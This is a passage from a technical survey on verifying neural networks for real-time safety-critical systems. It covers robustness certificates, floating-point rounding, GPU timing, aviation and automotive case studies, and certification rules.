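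One certifier first computes a sensitivity limit for each pair of classes, which took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. At run time, the certifier compares each margin with the limit multiplied by the chosen radius. This takes about 8 milliseconds per output, including reading and printing text, regardless of the network's size. On MNIST, the network's answer was correct and certified for 95.4% of test images at a radius of 0.3.

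On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.141, the certifier certified 46.1% of the images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified. More than a fifth of its certificates therefore applied to wrong answers. A car on the road has no correct label with which to separate those certificates from the useful ones.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) cut the 19 hours of preparation to about 20 seconds while also accounting for rounding errors. The check took an average of 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor. GPUPoly, a verifier that uses bound propagation, took 92 to 631 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, or about 3 to 19 camera frames.

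### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing provides certificates for a network whose Lipschitz constant nobody knows. A program adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a vote. A small change to the original image hardly alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class would receive at least a share p of all possible votes, the certified radius is

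σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The program can only estimate p from a sample, and a good estimate takes many passes, usually thousands to tens of thousands per image according to Hu and colleagues. If one pass takes 1 millisecond, 1,000 passes take as long as 30 camera frames and 10,000 take as long as 300. A graphics processor can run many passes at once if it has spare capacity.

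The program could also stop sampling at the deadline. In 33 milliseconds, it could use one pass to choose a class and 32 to vote. If all 32 agreed, p would be at least 0.81 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.22. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius would be 0.80. Smoothing can therefore meet a deadline, but the certificates are smaller, and images on which the vote is close get none.

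The certificates also hold only with a chosen probability. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and consider even that unacceptable for critical uses. At 30 frames per second, a 0.1% rate would produce a false certificate about every 33 seconds.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares smoothing with a Lipschitz certificate on a network that assigns a class to every pixel. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy passes to do better than the Lipschitz certificate, which was over 2,000 times faster at equal robustness. However, both methods used a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant in this comparison. Smoothing on an unconstrained network did better than the Lipschitz certificate in one setting, using 120 passes.

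### Reusing earlier proofs

Lipschitz training and the division into two modules both require a new network. Proof reuse keeps the existing network and is meant to avoid repeating work when the next problem resembles an earlier one.

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, which verifies images together if they belong to the same class and activate similar neurons. It analyses each image separately through the first layers, then merges the results and tries to prove the whole group robust at once. If this fails, it removes the image most likely to be at fault, checks it separately and continues with the others.

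Merging the input images would not work. Even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by a third of the full brightness range in at least one pixel, so a set containing both would include many images that look like neither. Merging is more practical in deeper layers, where images of the same class become more alike, but large groups still cause problems because merging can increase the number of undecided neurons.

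BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than checking the images one at a time, and 4.1 times faster at best, which cut a 24-hour job to 6 hours. This speedup is useful before deployment but far too small to meet a frame's deadline. A proof that takes 10 seconds would have to become 300 times faster to fit into 33 milliseconds. A camera also delivers its images one by one, so collecting a group of eight takes about a quarter of a second.

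Shared certificates, which Marc Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2022, are better suited to new images. As Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe the method, a program takes several hours to verify a large set of training images and generalise the intermediate results into templates. These are regions inside the network from which every path leads to the same class. The analysis of a new image starts as usual, but if the computed bounds at some layer fit inside a template, the proof is complete and the remaining layers need no analysis.

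Like the selective shield, this lowers the average time but not the worst case, because an image that matches no template needs the full analysis plus the failed comparisons. An engineer could keep the running time fixed by treating "no match" as inconclusive, but this would produce fewer proofs.

Proofs can also carry over between versions of a network. In the same year, Shubham Ugare and colleagues reused templates across several approximate versions of one network, such as a manufacturer might make to save memory. This saves time on each new version, but verification still happens before the vehicle receives that version. None of the speedups that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report makes a check fast enough to meet a real-time deadline.

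### When there is no certificate

The methods suit different inputs and leave the machine with different options when a proof is missing.

| Method | Inputs it can handle | Accuracy lost | Work left at run time | If no certificate exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified regions and a shield | A few sensor readings | 0 to 12 points of task success | A lookup and sometimes the full shield | The shield checks the action and may replace it |
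| Lipschitz-certified network | Photographs | Modest on CIFAR-10, severe on ImageNet | One pass and a margin check | The network can decline to answer |
| Shared certificates | Images similar to the training set | None | Part or all of a bound calculation | The analysis continues and may be inconclusive |

Only the shield provides a response that keeps the machine moving. GloRo, a training method for Lipschitz networks, adds an extra class that the network outputs when the margin is too small, to signal that it is abstaining. The vehicle's other systems must then select an action.

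The system could abstain often. If camera frames were as hard as CIFAR-10 pictures, the best network in the table would fail to give a correct and certified answer on 18% of them, or about five frames per second. This may be tolerable for road signs, because a car that remembers signs needs only one good view of each. An emergency braking system can't wait as long. If it braked at every uncertified frame, the car would hardly move. If it relied on the last certified frame instead, a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel more than 3 metres without a current proof during five uncertified frames in a row.

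## Whether a proof still holds on the deployed hardware

Even a certified frame may have a weaker guarantee than its certificate implies. Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, with no rounding and no running time. The program in the car rounds its intermediate results, which can change the network's answer, and shares its chip with other programs, which can make the answer late.

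### Why the order of addition matters

Networks usually run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits plus an exponent that sets the scale. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can store 16,777,216 exactly but not 16,777,217, so the order of a sum affects the result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

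In the first line, the computer rounds the sum in brackets back to 16,777,216 and the 1 disappears. The 64-bit format has room for more digits and gives 1 both times.

Rounding errors are usually far smaller than this. One 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about 6 parts in 100 million. A neuron that adds 1,000 products can accumulate roughly 1,000 times that error, or 0.006% of the products' combined size, which could invalidate a proof that one class outscores another by a tiny margin.

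*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single neuron. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of a ReLU, computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003. The program therefore violates the specification "a larger input never gives a smaller output", even though the formula satisfies it.

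Several things can change between the laboratory and the vehicle.

| What changes | Effect on the arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Precision | Many verifiers calculate with 64-bit numbers, while the deployed network may use 32 or 16 bits |
| Processor | A GPU (graphics processor) splits a sum among many cores and may combine the parts in a different order from a CPU, or from its own previous run |
| Images per run | A software library may choose one routine for a single image and another for ten |
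| Compiler and libraries | Optimisation merges layers and replaces routines with faster ones that round differently |
| 8-bit integers | Engineers round every weight to one of 256 values, which produces a different network |

Optimisation of this kind is common. Before the Jetson tests in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, the researchers converted each network with NVIDIA's TensorRT software, which merges layers and picks the fastest routines for the particular chip. A proof about the original network does not cover the merged layers or the selected routines.

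Converting a network's numbers to 8-bit integers, called quantization, changes them most. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the 256 permitted values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight can change by up to about 0.004. A proof about the original network gives little assurance about the quantized one, so the engineer has to verify the quantized network itself. But that second proof may be easier to trust, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits.

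### Proofs that failed on the running program

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem can occur in practice. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two ordinary image classifiers. They adjusted the brightness of test images until the robustness proof only just succeeded, then searched for a permitted change that made the actual program misclassify the image.

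They ran the same networks through five CPU and GPU routines, all using 32-bit numbers. They found counterexamples for 1 to 7 of 32 MNIST digits and 6 to 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 pictures, depending on the routine. The highest counts came from a GPU routine that uses the Winograd method, which saves multiplications but rounds much less accurately.

Szász and colleagues asked whether any verifier is sound for the deployed program, even for networks deliberately built to behave differently in different environments. They tested their networks in two software libraries, on CPUs and GPUs, with one image or ten at a time, and separately at 32-bit and 64-bit precision. In one library, a network on a GPU classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly when it received ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it received one at a time. Engineers often test networks on batches of images, whereas a car's camera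 delivers images one at a time.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. The eight included β-CROWN, one of the methods used in the competition winner α,β-CROWN. None was sound for the deployed program. All caught the easiest of the misleading networks, but each missed at least two others. Four also caught a harder network, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck because their theory does not guarantee it.

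One of the networks missed by every verifier behaved normally in all the environments tested, because its hidden behaviour appears only when numbers are added in an unusual order. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, since it is hard to list every order that a complicated system might use. An engineer who controls the whole system could reasonably accept a weaker guarantee.

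The failures occur because interval propagation adds numbers in one particular order, and its bounds may not contain the result of adding them in another. If the deployed program always uses one known order and precision, and the verifier follows both, interval propagation is sound for that program. The verifier can't follow the order on a GPU that changes it from run to run, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst possible order is NP-hard.

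### The size of the risk for ordinary networks

To build a misleading network, someone must be able to tamper with the weights and must know the target system. That is a concern for a manufacturer that buys trained networks from outside. A manufacturer that trains its own mainly needs to know how often rounding alone breaks a proof, and the evidence so far is reassuring at 32-bit precision.

Murray looked for false certificates from the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct for exact arithmetic. On three ordinary networks, he found counterexamples only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, measured as Euclidean distance. Raising one pixel by one level out of 255 is a change of about 0.004, roughly 2,000 times the largest of these. At the distances the certifier normally uses, 0.14 to 0.3, the search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

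At 16 bits, the corresponding distances ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009, and the largest equals two levels in a single pixel. These changes are still small, but a camera can record them.

Murray also altered the weights on purpose. The altered MNIST network lost less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 7.9% of the certificates for the altered CIFAR-10 network were also false. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from ordinary ones because its calculation does not account for the size of the rounding errors.

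Manino and colleagues translated two sets of networks from the 2022 verification competition into C, a language common in embedded systems, and rechecked the published counterexamples. For 2 of the 208 specifications that tools had refuted, none of the counterexamples worked in the C program. This result is about counterexamples, not proofs, but it suggests that borderline cases are uncommon.

### Verification that includes the rounding

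A direct remedy is to verify the C program itself. General-purpose software verifiers already follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic, so Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 problems, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

On average, the tools gave a correct answer on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo reported 10 false properties as proved, which is a more dangerous error than a false alarm. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, though they did not modify it for the test.

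Most of the successes were on single layers and functions. One group of 296 problems used small control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, for tasks such as balancing a pole and docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other seven tools solved none. Progress has not been steady either. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 problems with 10 errors, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

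Murray's remedy handles larger networks by adding one term to the Lipschitz check, which compares the margin m with the sensitivity limit L multiplied by the permitted change ε. With rounding, the requirement becomes

m > Lε + E,

where E limits the combined rounding error at the original image and at any permitted variation of it. The worst-case value of E can be very pessimistic. For work before deployment, the certifier can tighten it by also running the network at 64 bits and measuring the actual errors.

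The table shows the share of test inputs that received a certificate. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements with 28 values each.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit, worst-case E | 32-bit, measured E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

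The heavy loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the size of the input relative to the permitted change, not from the size of the network. Rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, and a CIFAR-10 picture is about 207 times as large as the permitted change, compared with 35 times for a handwriting image. A handwriting classifier with the same architecture lost only 1.2 percentage points.

The smallest image network here has 216,000 parameters, and the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network alone has about 1.6 million. Measuring E made the check take two to three times as long per image as using the worst case. GPUPoly, which can also account for rounding, lost far more certificates. On CIFAR-10, its share of images both classified correctly and certified fell from 41% to 3%, even though Murray counted its rounding errors generously.

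The method certified nothing at 16 bits. Its guarantee also assumes that the computer rounds every operation separately in the standard way, so Murray ran the networks with simple CPU code instead of an ordinary machine-learning library. The guarantee does not yet cover optimised GPU routines that merge several operations, although a converted network in a car would use them.

The VNN-COMP competition faces a similar problem when it judges answers. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's limits. This effectively changed the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

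In the 2026 competition, a counterexample had to satisfy the input limits exactly. The organisers checked its output by running it through one fixed version of a standard program on a CPU. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer could not discredit another tool's proof. This check needs only one run of the network, so it works even for the competition's largest networks, which have 138 million parameters. It does not test whether a proof still holds under rounding, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a very close case could still come out differently on another computer.

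### Why running times on a GPU are hard to bound

If a brake controller must respond within 50 milliseconds, a correct answer that arrives later is of little use, even with a correct proof. *Warp-Level CFG Construction for GPU Kernel WCET Analysis* (2023) describes how a timing tool for an ordinary processor works out the possible paths through a program, assigns each piece its longest duration and calculates the slowest path. Finding the path should be easy for a typical network, because it performs nearly the same operations on every input. It is harder to determine how long each operation takes when thousands of them compete for the same memory.

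A GPU divides its threads into blocks and each block into groups called warps. Rules inside the driver assign blocks to cores at run time, so an engineer may not know which blocks will compete. In *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation*, Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025) derive an upper limit on one block's execution time by adding a term for interference from other warps to the time a warp needs alone. They tested the formula in simulation and on matrix multiplication, the main operation in most networks, and call it a first building block. A complete network uses many blocks in many successive programs, called kernels.

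*Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and He, 2026) adds dependencies between whole kernels to fix more of the order in which they run, which makes the total time easier to bound. Its worst-case time limits were up to 32.8% lower than those of earlier methods.

The CPU adds further variation, because it normally starts the GPU's work on each camera frame and waits for the result. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, point out that Linux may delay either step to run something else. Real-time operating systems schedule more predictably, but most do not support GPU software.

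Sinha and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore removed the CPU from the loop. Camera data goes straight into GPU memory, and a program that never leaves the GPU processes each frame as it arrives. With a camera at 60 frames per second, the variation in total delay fell from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds, and the part due to software fell from 1.70 to 0.01. These measurements do not establish a worst-case execution time, but they show that much of the unpredictability came from outside the network.

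### What measurements on embedded boards show

In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran a small image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano board while other programs kept the board busy. The classifier had 100 milliseconds to classify each image. The table gives its times on the board's CPU.

| Other load on the board | Mean time | Time exceeded by 1% of runs |
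|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU at 25% | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU at 75% | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU at 75%, plus memory, wireless and disk activity | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The answers did not change, so an accuracy test would have shown no problem. In the second row, the mean is 33 milliseconds, but at least one run in a hundred missed the deadline.

On the GPU, the same classifier averaged 10.6 milliseconds with or without the extra load. The comparison is not exact, because the GPU version used 16-bit numbers and different software. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026), memory pressure affected the same two software packages differently on a board of this type, so an engineer who changes the package has to repeat the measurements.

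Swami also found that up to four other networks on the same GPU had no effect, but *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* found that a second network caused missed deadlines. This may be because Swami's classifier ran ten times per second and left the GPU mostly idle, while the main network in the other study ran at the highest rate it could sustain alone without missing a deadline.

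Under that heavier load, the board reached its power limit of about 20 watts and cut the GPU's clock speed, at times to nearly half. A larger board with a higher power limit, running at the smaller board's full clock speed, missed hardly any deadlines. An engineer who measures a network running alone on a cool board could therefore overlook the conditions that slow it down most.

### A verifier on the same chip

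None of these studies used a neural network verifier as the competing program, so we have to estimate whether one would make the network miss its deadline. Suppose a network takes 10 milliseconds to process a camera frame, and a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. Even interval propagation would add 20 to 40 milliseconds, for a total of 30 to 50, which could exceed the time between frames.

Running the network and the verifier at the same time doesn't remove the problem. A technique called green contexts can reserve part of a GPU for each program, but this leaves the network with fewer cores. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a large image classifier processed 33 images per second with the whole GPU and 18 with half of it, so it could keep up with a camera running at 30 frames per second only if a verifier wasn't using the other half.

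Green contexts also leave the memory shared. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured the effect on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a compact computer whose CPU and GPU use the same memory. While a language model ran on the GPU, robot tasks on the CPU, such as mapping nearby obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. Restricting the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 cores barely helped. On a server whose GPU has separate memory, the same tasks did not slow down.

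This is a problem for any monitor that runs on the CPU while a network runs on the GPU. With the same slowdown, a check that takes 25 milliseconds on an otherwise idle machine would take 43 to 63, which could exceed the 50-millisecond control period. A small vision network would probably interfere less than a language model, which reads about 15 gigabytes from memory for each token it produces.

Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, reduces the interference by dividing the GPU's work into groups of layers. It estimates how much memory traffic each CPU task can tolerate and still meet its deadline, and pauses the GPU between groups when necessary. It kept missed CPU deadlines within a target of 2%, which still allows 24 misses a minute at 20 commands per second. That might be acceptable for a task that can skip an occasional cycle, but not for braking. Bound propagation also works through a network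 layer by layer, so a scheduler could perhaps pause a verifier in the same way.

Running the verifier on a separate processor would avoid most of this interference, but the verifier would then have to reproduce the precision and order of operations of a network running on a different chip. Both difficulties are smaller for a controller with a hundred neurons on a simple processor that does one thing at a time. The compiled program fixes the order of every addition, and engineers can derive a worst-case execution time, as Lübke and Schupp did for their reachability check on an industrial microcontroller. A network that processes camera images needs far more computing power than such a chip provides.

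## Case reports and certification rules from industry

The best-documented industrial case comes from aviation and involves networks of only 300 neurons. Aviation companies already use proofs to certify ordinary software. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus replaced traditional unit tests of safety-critical code with proofs, starting with programs for the A380, A400M and A350. Most published cases involving neural networks are prototypes, and none includes a verified network that controls a vehicle or aircraft in service.

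### A collision-avoidance system for drones

ACAS X is a family of systems meant to replace the one that now warns airline pilots of a possible collision. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, chooses one of five instructions every second: a gentle or sharp turn to either side, or no turn. Its designers worked out the best instruction for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table, which is too large for an aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

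Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each pairing of five possible previous instructions with nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Kuper and colleagues explain that the developers used many small networks because of hardware limits, and that this also made verification easier.

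Katz and colleagues used these networks to show that a verifier could handle a realistic controller. One of their ten properties requires the network to order a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In a comparison in *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the property held for 42 of the 45 networks. Katz and colleagues' verifier took almost eight hours to check all 45, and a newer one, ReluVal, took about seven minutes. Both are fast enough for work on the ground. A faster verifier could perhaps repeat some of these checks within the one-second cycle, but repeating them would achieve nothing, because the property covers a fixed range of situations and one proof is valid for the whole flight.

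A network can satisfy this property and still cause a collision, because the property concerns a single decision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines the closed loop instead. The analysis assumes perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each instruction at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

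Their method works backwards from a collision:

1. It divides all the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, into about 1.3 million small sets of states.
2. For each set, it computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each instruction.
3. It rounds those earlier states to a grid and runs the network on each grid point. If the network would have given a different instruction there, the method discards that state.
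4. It repeats the calculation second by second. If no earlier states remain, the near-collision cannot happen. If the path leads back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the system is unsafe.

The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs in the same way. Bak and Tran replayed any unsafe path on the original networks to check whether the aircraft really came too close. They usually found a genuine case in less than a minute. In one, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network's turn command sent it back in.

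Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. About one simulated encounter in 88,000 ended in a near-collision when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and about one in 21 million did when their altitudes differed at first.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner), which took 32 minutes on a large server. The proof also checks for near-collisions only once per second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

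These results concern an early prototype, and the compressed version is still at the research stage in 2026. That year, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a different way to make it trustworthy. Their "safety net" runs the network on every point of the table's grid and stores the correct instruction wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the program checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds nothing. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, without needing a verifier.

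They built safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. The horizontal system takes up 4.8 mebibytes, and its networks are right at 99.65% of grid points. The vertical system takes up 223 mebibytes, nearly all of it for the exceptions, although its networks are right 97.8% of the time. On a desktop processor, an average decision took 20 microseconds in the horizontal system and 46 in the vertical one. An avionics processor would be slower and the worst case longer, but the one-second cycle leaves a large margin.

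The guarantee has two limits. Real aircraft are seldom exactly on a grid point, so the program rounds to the nearest one, whereas the original table interpolates between neighbouring points. Agreement with the table also proves safety only if the table is safe. Christensen and colleagues add that a production system would have far more states. They estimate that the horizontal system would have over a billion per subsystem instead of about 54,000, so the small sizes don't apply to it.

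### Collins Aerospace, Boeing and the European regulator

Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment, has published more about neural network verification than most companies. In April 2023 it completed a joint report called ForMuLA with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the work. The report's example was a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, so that maintenance staff on the ground can plan a replacement.

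The project used formal methods to check the network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. In his slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins also mentions monotonicity, meaning the output moves in only one direction as an input grows. For a bearing, one might require that more wear never leads to a longer predicted life. EASA's summary, which recommends no particular tool, concludes that formal methods can help meet some certification objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle larger problems.

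This is the clearest case of a regulator and a manufacturer trying neural network verification together. It doesn't involve real-time control, since a maintenance estimate can take minutes or hours.

Collins also took part in work on networks that fly aircraft. Cofer's slides describe a demonstration in which a Boeing test aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft. A neural network planned how to avoid it, and a backup planner prepared an alternative. In this simplex architecture, a monitor from Collins predicted where both aircraft would go, assessed the two plans and selected one. The scenarios included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network, which tests whether the monitor catches a bad plan. The slides give no running times, and the monitor assessed the planned path, not the network that produced it.

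Collins used the verifier Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The researchers published this result, which shows that companies sometimes disclose faults in their prototypes.

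*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* reports a similar exercise on two systems developed by Boeing, using another verifier, Venus. The analysis either established the conditions under which the systems operate safely or produced counterexamples. Aircraft taxiing is a popular subject for such research, but the taxiing study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used only a simulated aircraft.

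In line with this record, Cofer suggests that companies start with networks whose failure would have minor consequences, or with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs. He thinks the second group can meet even the highest safety level, because engineers can prove the absence of unintended behaviour or test the input space very densely. In a talk published by MathWorks, Collins presented a method of this kind that splits a small input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a chosen limit in each one. Cofer expects camera networks to remain difficult where the highest level of assurance is necessary.

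### Cars

The car industry's published cases are fewer and less advanced. Abinsula, an Italian technology company, is developing an electronic rear-view mirror that uses four high-definition cameras at up to 60 frames per second and can warn the driver of hazards. Eramo, Fanni and colleagues (2022) described in *Verification of Neural Networks* how they planned to verify its object detector. They proved nothing about it because YOLO, the detector they considered nearly ideal, was far too large to verify. It had 109 convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns, compared with 11 in the networks of the previous year's verification competition.

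They proposed shrinking the network or verifying only the most important parts. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but even the 2026 competition used a reduced version of YOLO. Checking every frame would also leave very little time. If one computer handled all four cameras in turn at full speed, it would have about 4 milliseconds per frame, including the time to run the detector.

Automated parking is closer to what current tools can handle. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, including researchers from Audi, tested a network that parks a simulated Audi e-tron. The network receives 61 distances from a laser scanner, the previous second's readings and some data from the car, and issues steering, throttle and brake commands five times per second.

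The researchers chose three situations in which the car could hit a parked vehicle and defined two dangerous commands for each, such as strong acceleration to the left. According to the verifier Marabou, the network gave none of these six commands. But each situation was a single recorded set of sensor readings, so running the network once on each would have given the same answer. The researchers left verification over ranges of inputs to future work.

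The next experiment added random noise to the scanner readings and ran Marabou on 1,000 noisy versions at each noise level. In one test, 11% of the versions led to the dangerous command. At high noise levels, the car often stayed where it was, which would give the system time to ask the driver to take over. These results come from sampling, so they are not a proof, and none of the work involved a real car.

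Academic papers also describe simulated systems as real-world case studies. Tran and colleagues use that phrase for an adaptive cruise control system in which a small network keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. They had trained the network on a simplified, frictionless model of the car. With that model, the verification tool proved the system safe when the car ahead started at 29 to 30 metres per second. After they added a small friction term, the system was unsafe in every case they tried. A carmaker would need to know this, but the study didn't include a production network or a road test.

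### A satellite and other machines

A proof can leave much of a product unverified, as a case from the space industry shows. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), at the electronics company Thales and the Swedish university KTH, describe their algorithm in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*. It is meant to run on a satellite and detect early signs of failure in its reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. The algorithm estimates friction from measurements, summarises the changes as histograms and passes these to two neural networks with ten hidden neurons each.

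Marabou can easily handle networks this small, but no available tool could analyse the complicated Python calculations that process the data beforehand. The researchers therefore added noise to each series of measurements ten times, calculated the ten histograms and recorded the highest and lowest value of every bar. Marabou then tried to prove that the network gives the same answer for every histogram within those limits.

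The proof is sound for the network but not for the whole algorithm, because another noisy series could produce a histogram outside the limits. With random noise, an eleventh histogram has up to a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of falling outside the range of the first ten at any particular bar. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge this gap but found that adding repetitions changed the limits little, so a histogram that falls outside them may do so only slightly.

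The method still gave engineers useful results. Changing the strength of the signals by more than 2% often altered the reported urgency of a fault, but had much less effect on whether the network detected a fault. For one network, Longuet and colleagues also found simple conditions on the histogram that guarantee the answer "no fault", "low urgency" or "high urgency", but found none for medium urgency. They carried out the verification before deployment and do not report that the algorithm has flown.

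In slides on his research, Johnson describes a project with the defence company Northrop Grumman to verify networks that identify obstacles for underwater vehicles from sonar data. Comparable reports from railways, medicine and energy are hard to find. For medical devices, for example, Swami tested whether a network produced its outputs on time but did not try to prove that they were robust.

### What the rules ask for

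No rule examined here requires proofs for neural networks in general. If a regulator did require them, companies would have to produce them whether or not they published the results.

EASA has gone furthest, with concept papers that set out what a company should show when it uses machine learning in an aircraft. EASA (2026) gives their status in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. Issue 02, from March 2024, is published guidance. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and opened it for comment for ten weeks. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that act with little or no human intervention.

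Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. That work was still under way in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

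In parallel, a joint committee of the engineering organisations SAE and EUROCAE is preparing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) describes it as still in development. According to Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, companies are expected to show that a network generalises to new inputs, that small disturbances do not cause large changes in its output, and that it copes with inputs at the edge of its intended range. The second property, called stability in the draft, corresponds to local robustness.

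| Document | Status | Formal proof | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | An expected way to meet some objectives | Testing and monitoring in operation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | In development | One possible way to show stability and robustness | Tests of the finished program on its hardware |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023, voluntary | Explains how to use it | Statistical testing alongside proofs |
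| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with obligations phased in | Not mentioned | Measures suited to the risk |

EASA's documents differ in how strongly they favour proofs. ForMuLA presented formal methods as what Cofer calls an "anticipated means of compliance", and Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) write that aviation guidelines advocate their use. Christensen and colleagues interpret Issue 02 to mean that tests alone cannot establish correct behaviour over a large input space. However, EASA's 2026 conference paper lists robustness testing and performance monitoring but does not mention formal proof. A company can apparently choose its method, as long as the evidence matches the risk.

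ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only one of these documents devoted to formal methods. ISO/IEC (2023) describes it as a methodology for obtaining proofs, counterexamples or inconclusive results, intended to complement statistical testing. It gives guidance on using formal methods but does not require their use. A draft specification on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, also covers formal methods. In 2024, ISO published PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Compliance with it is also voluntary.

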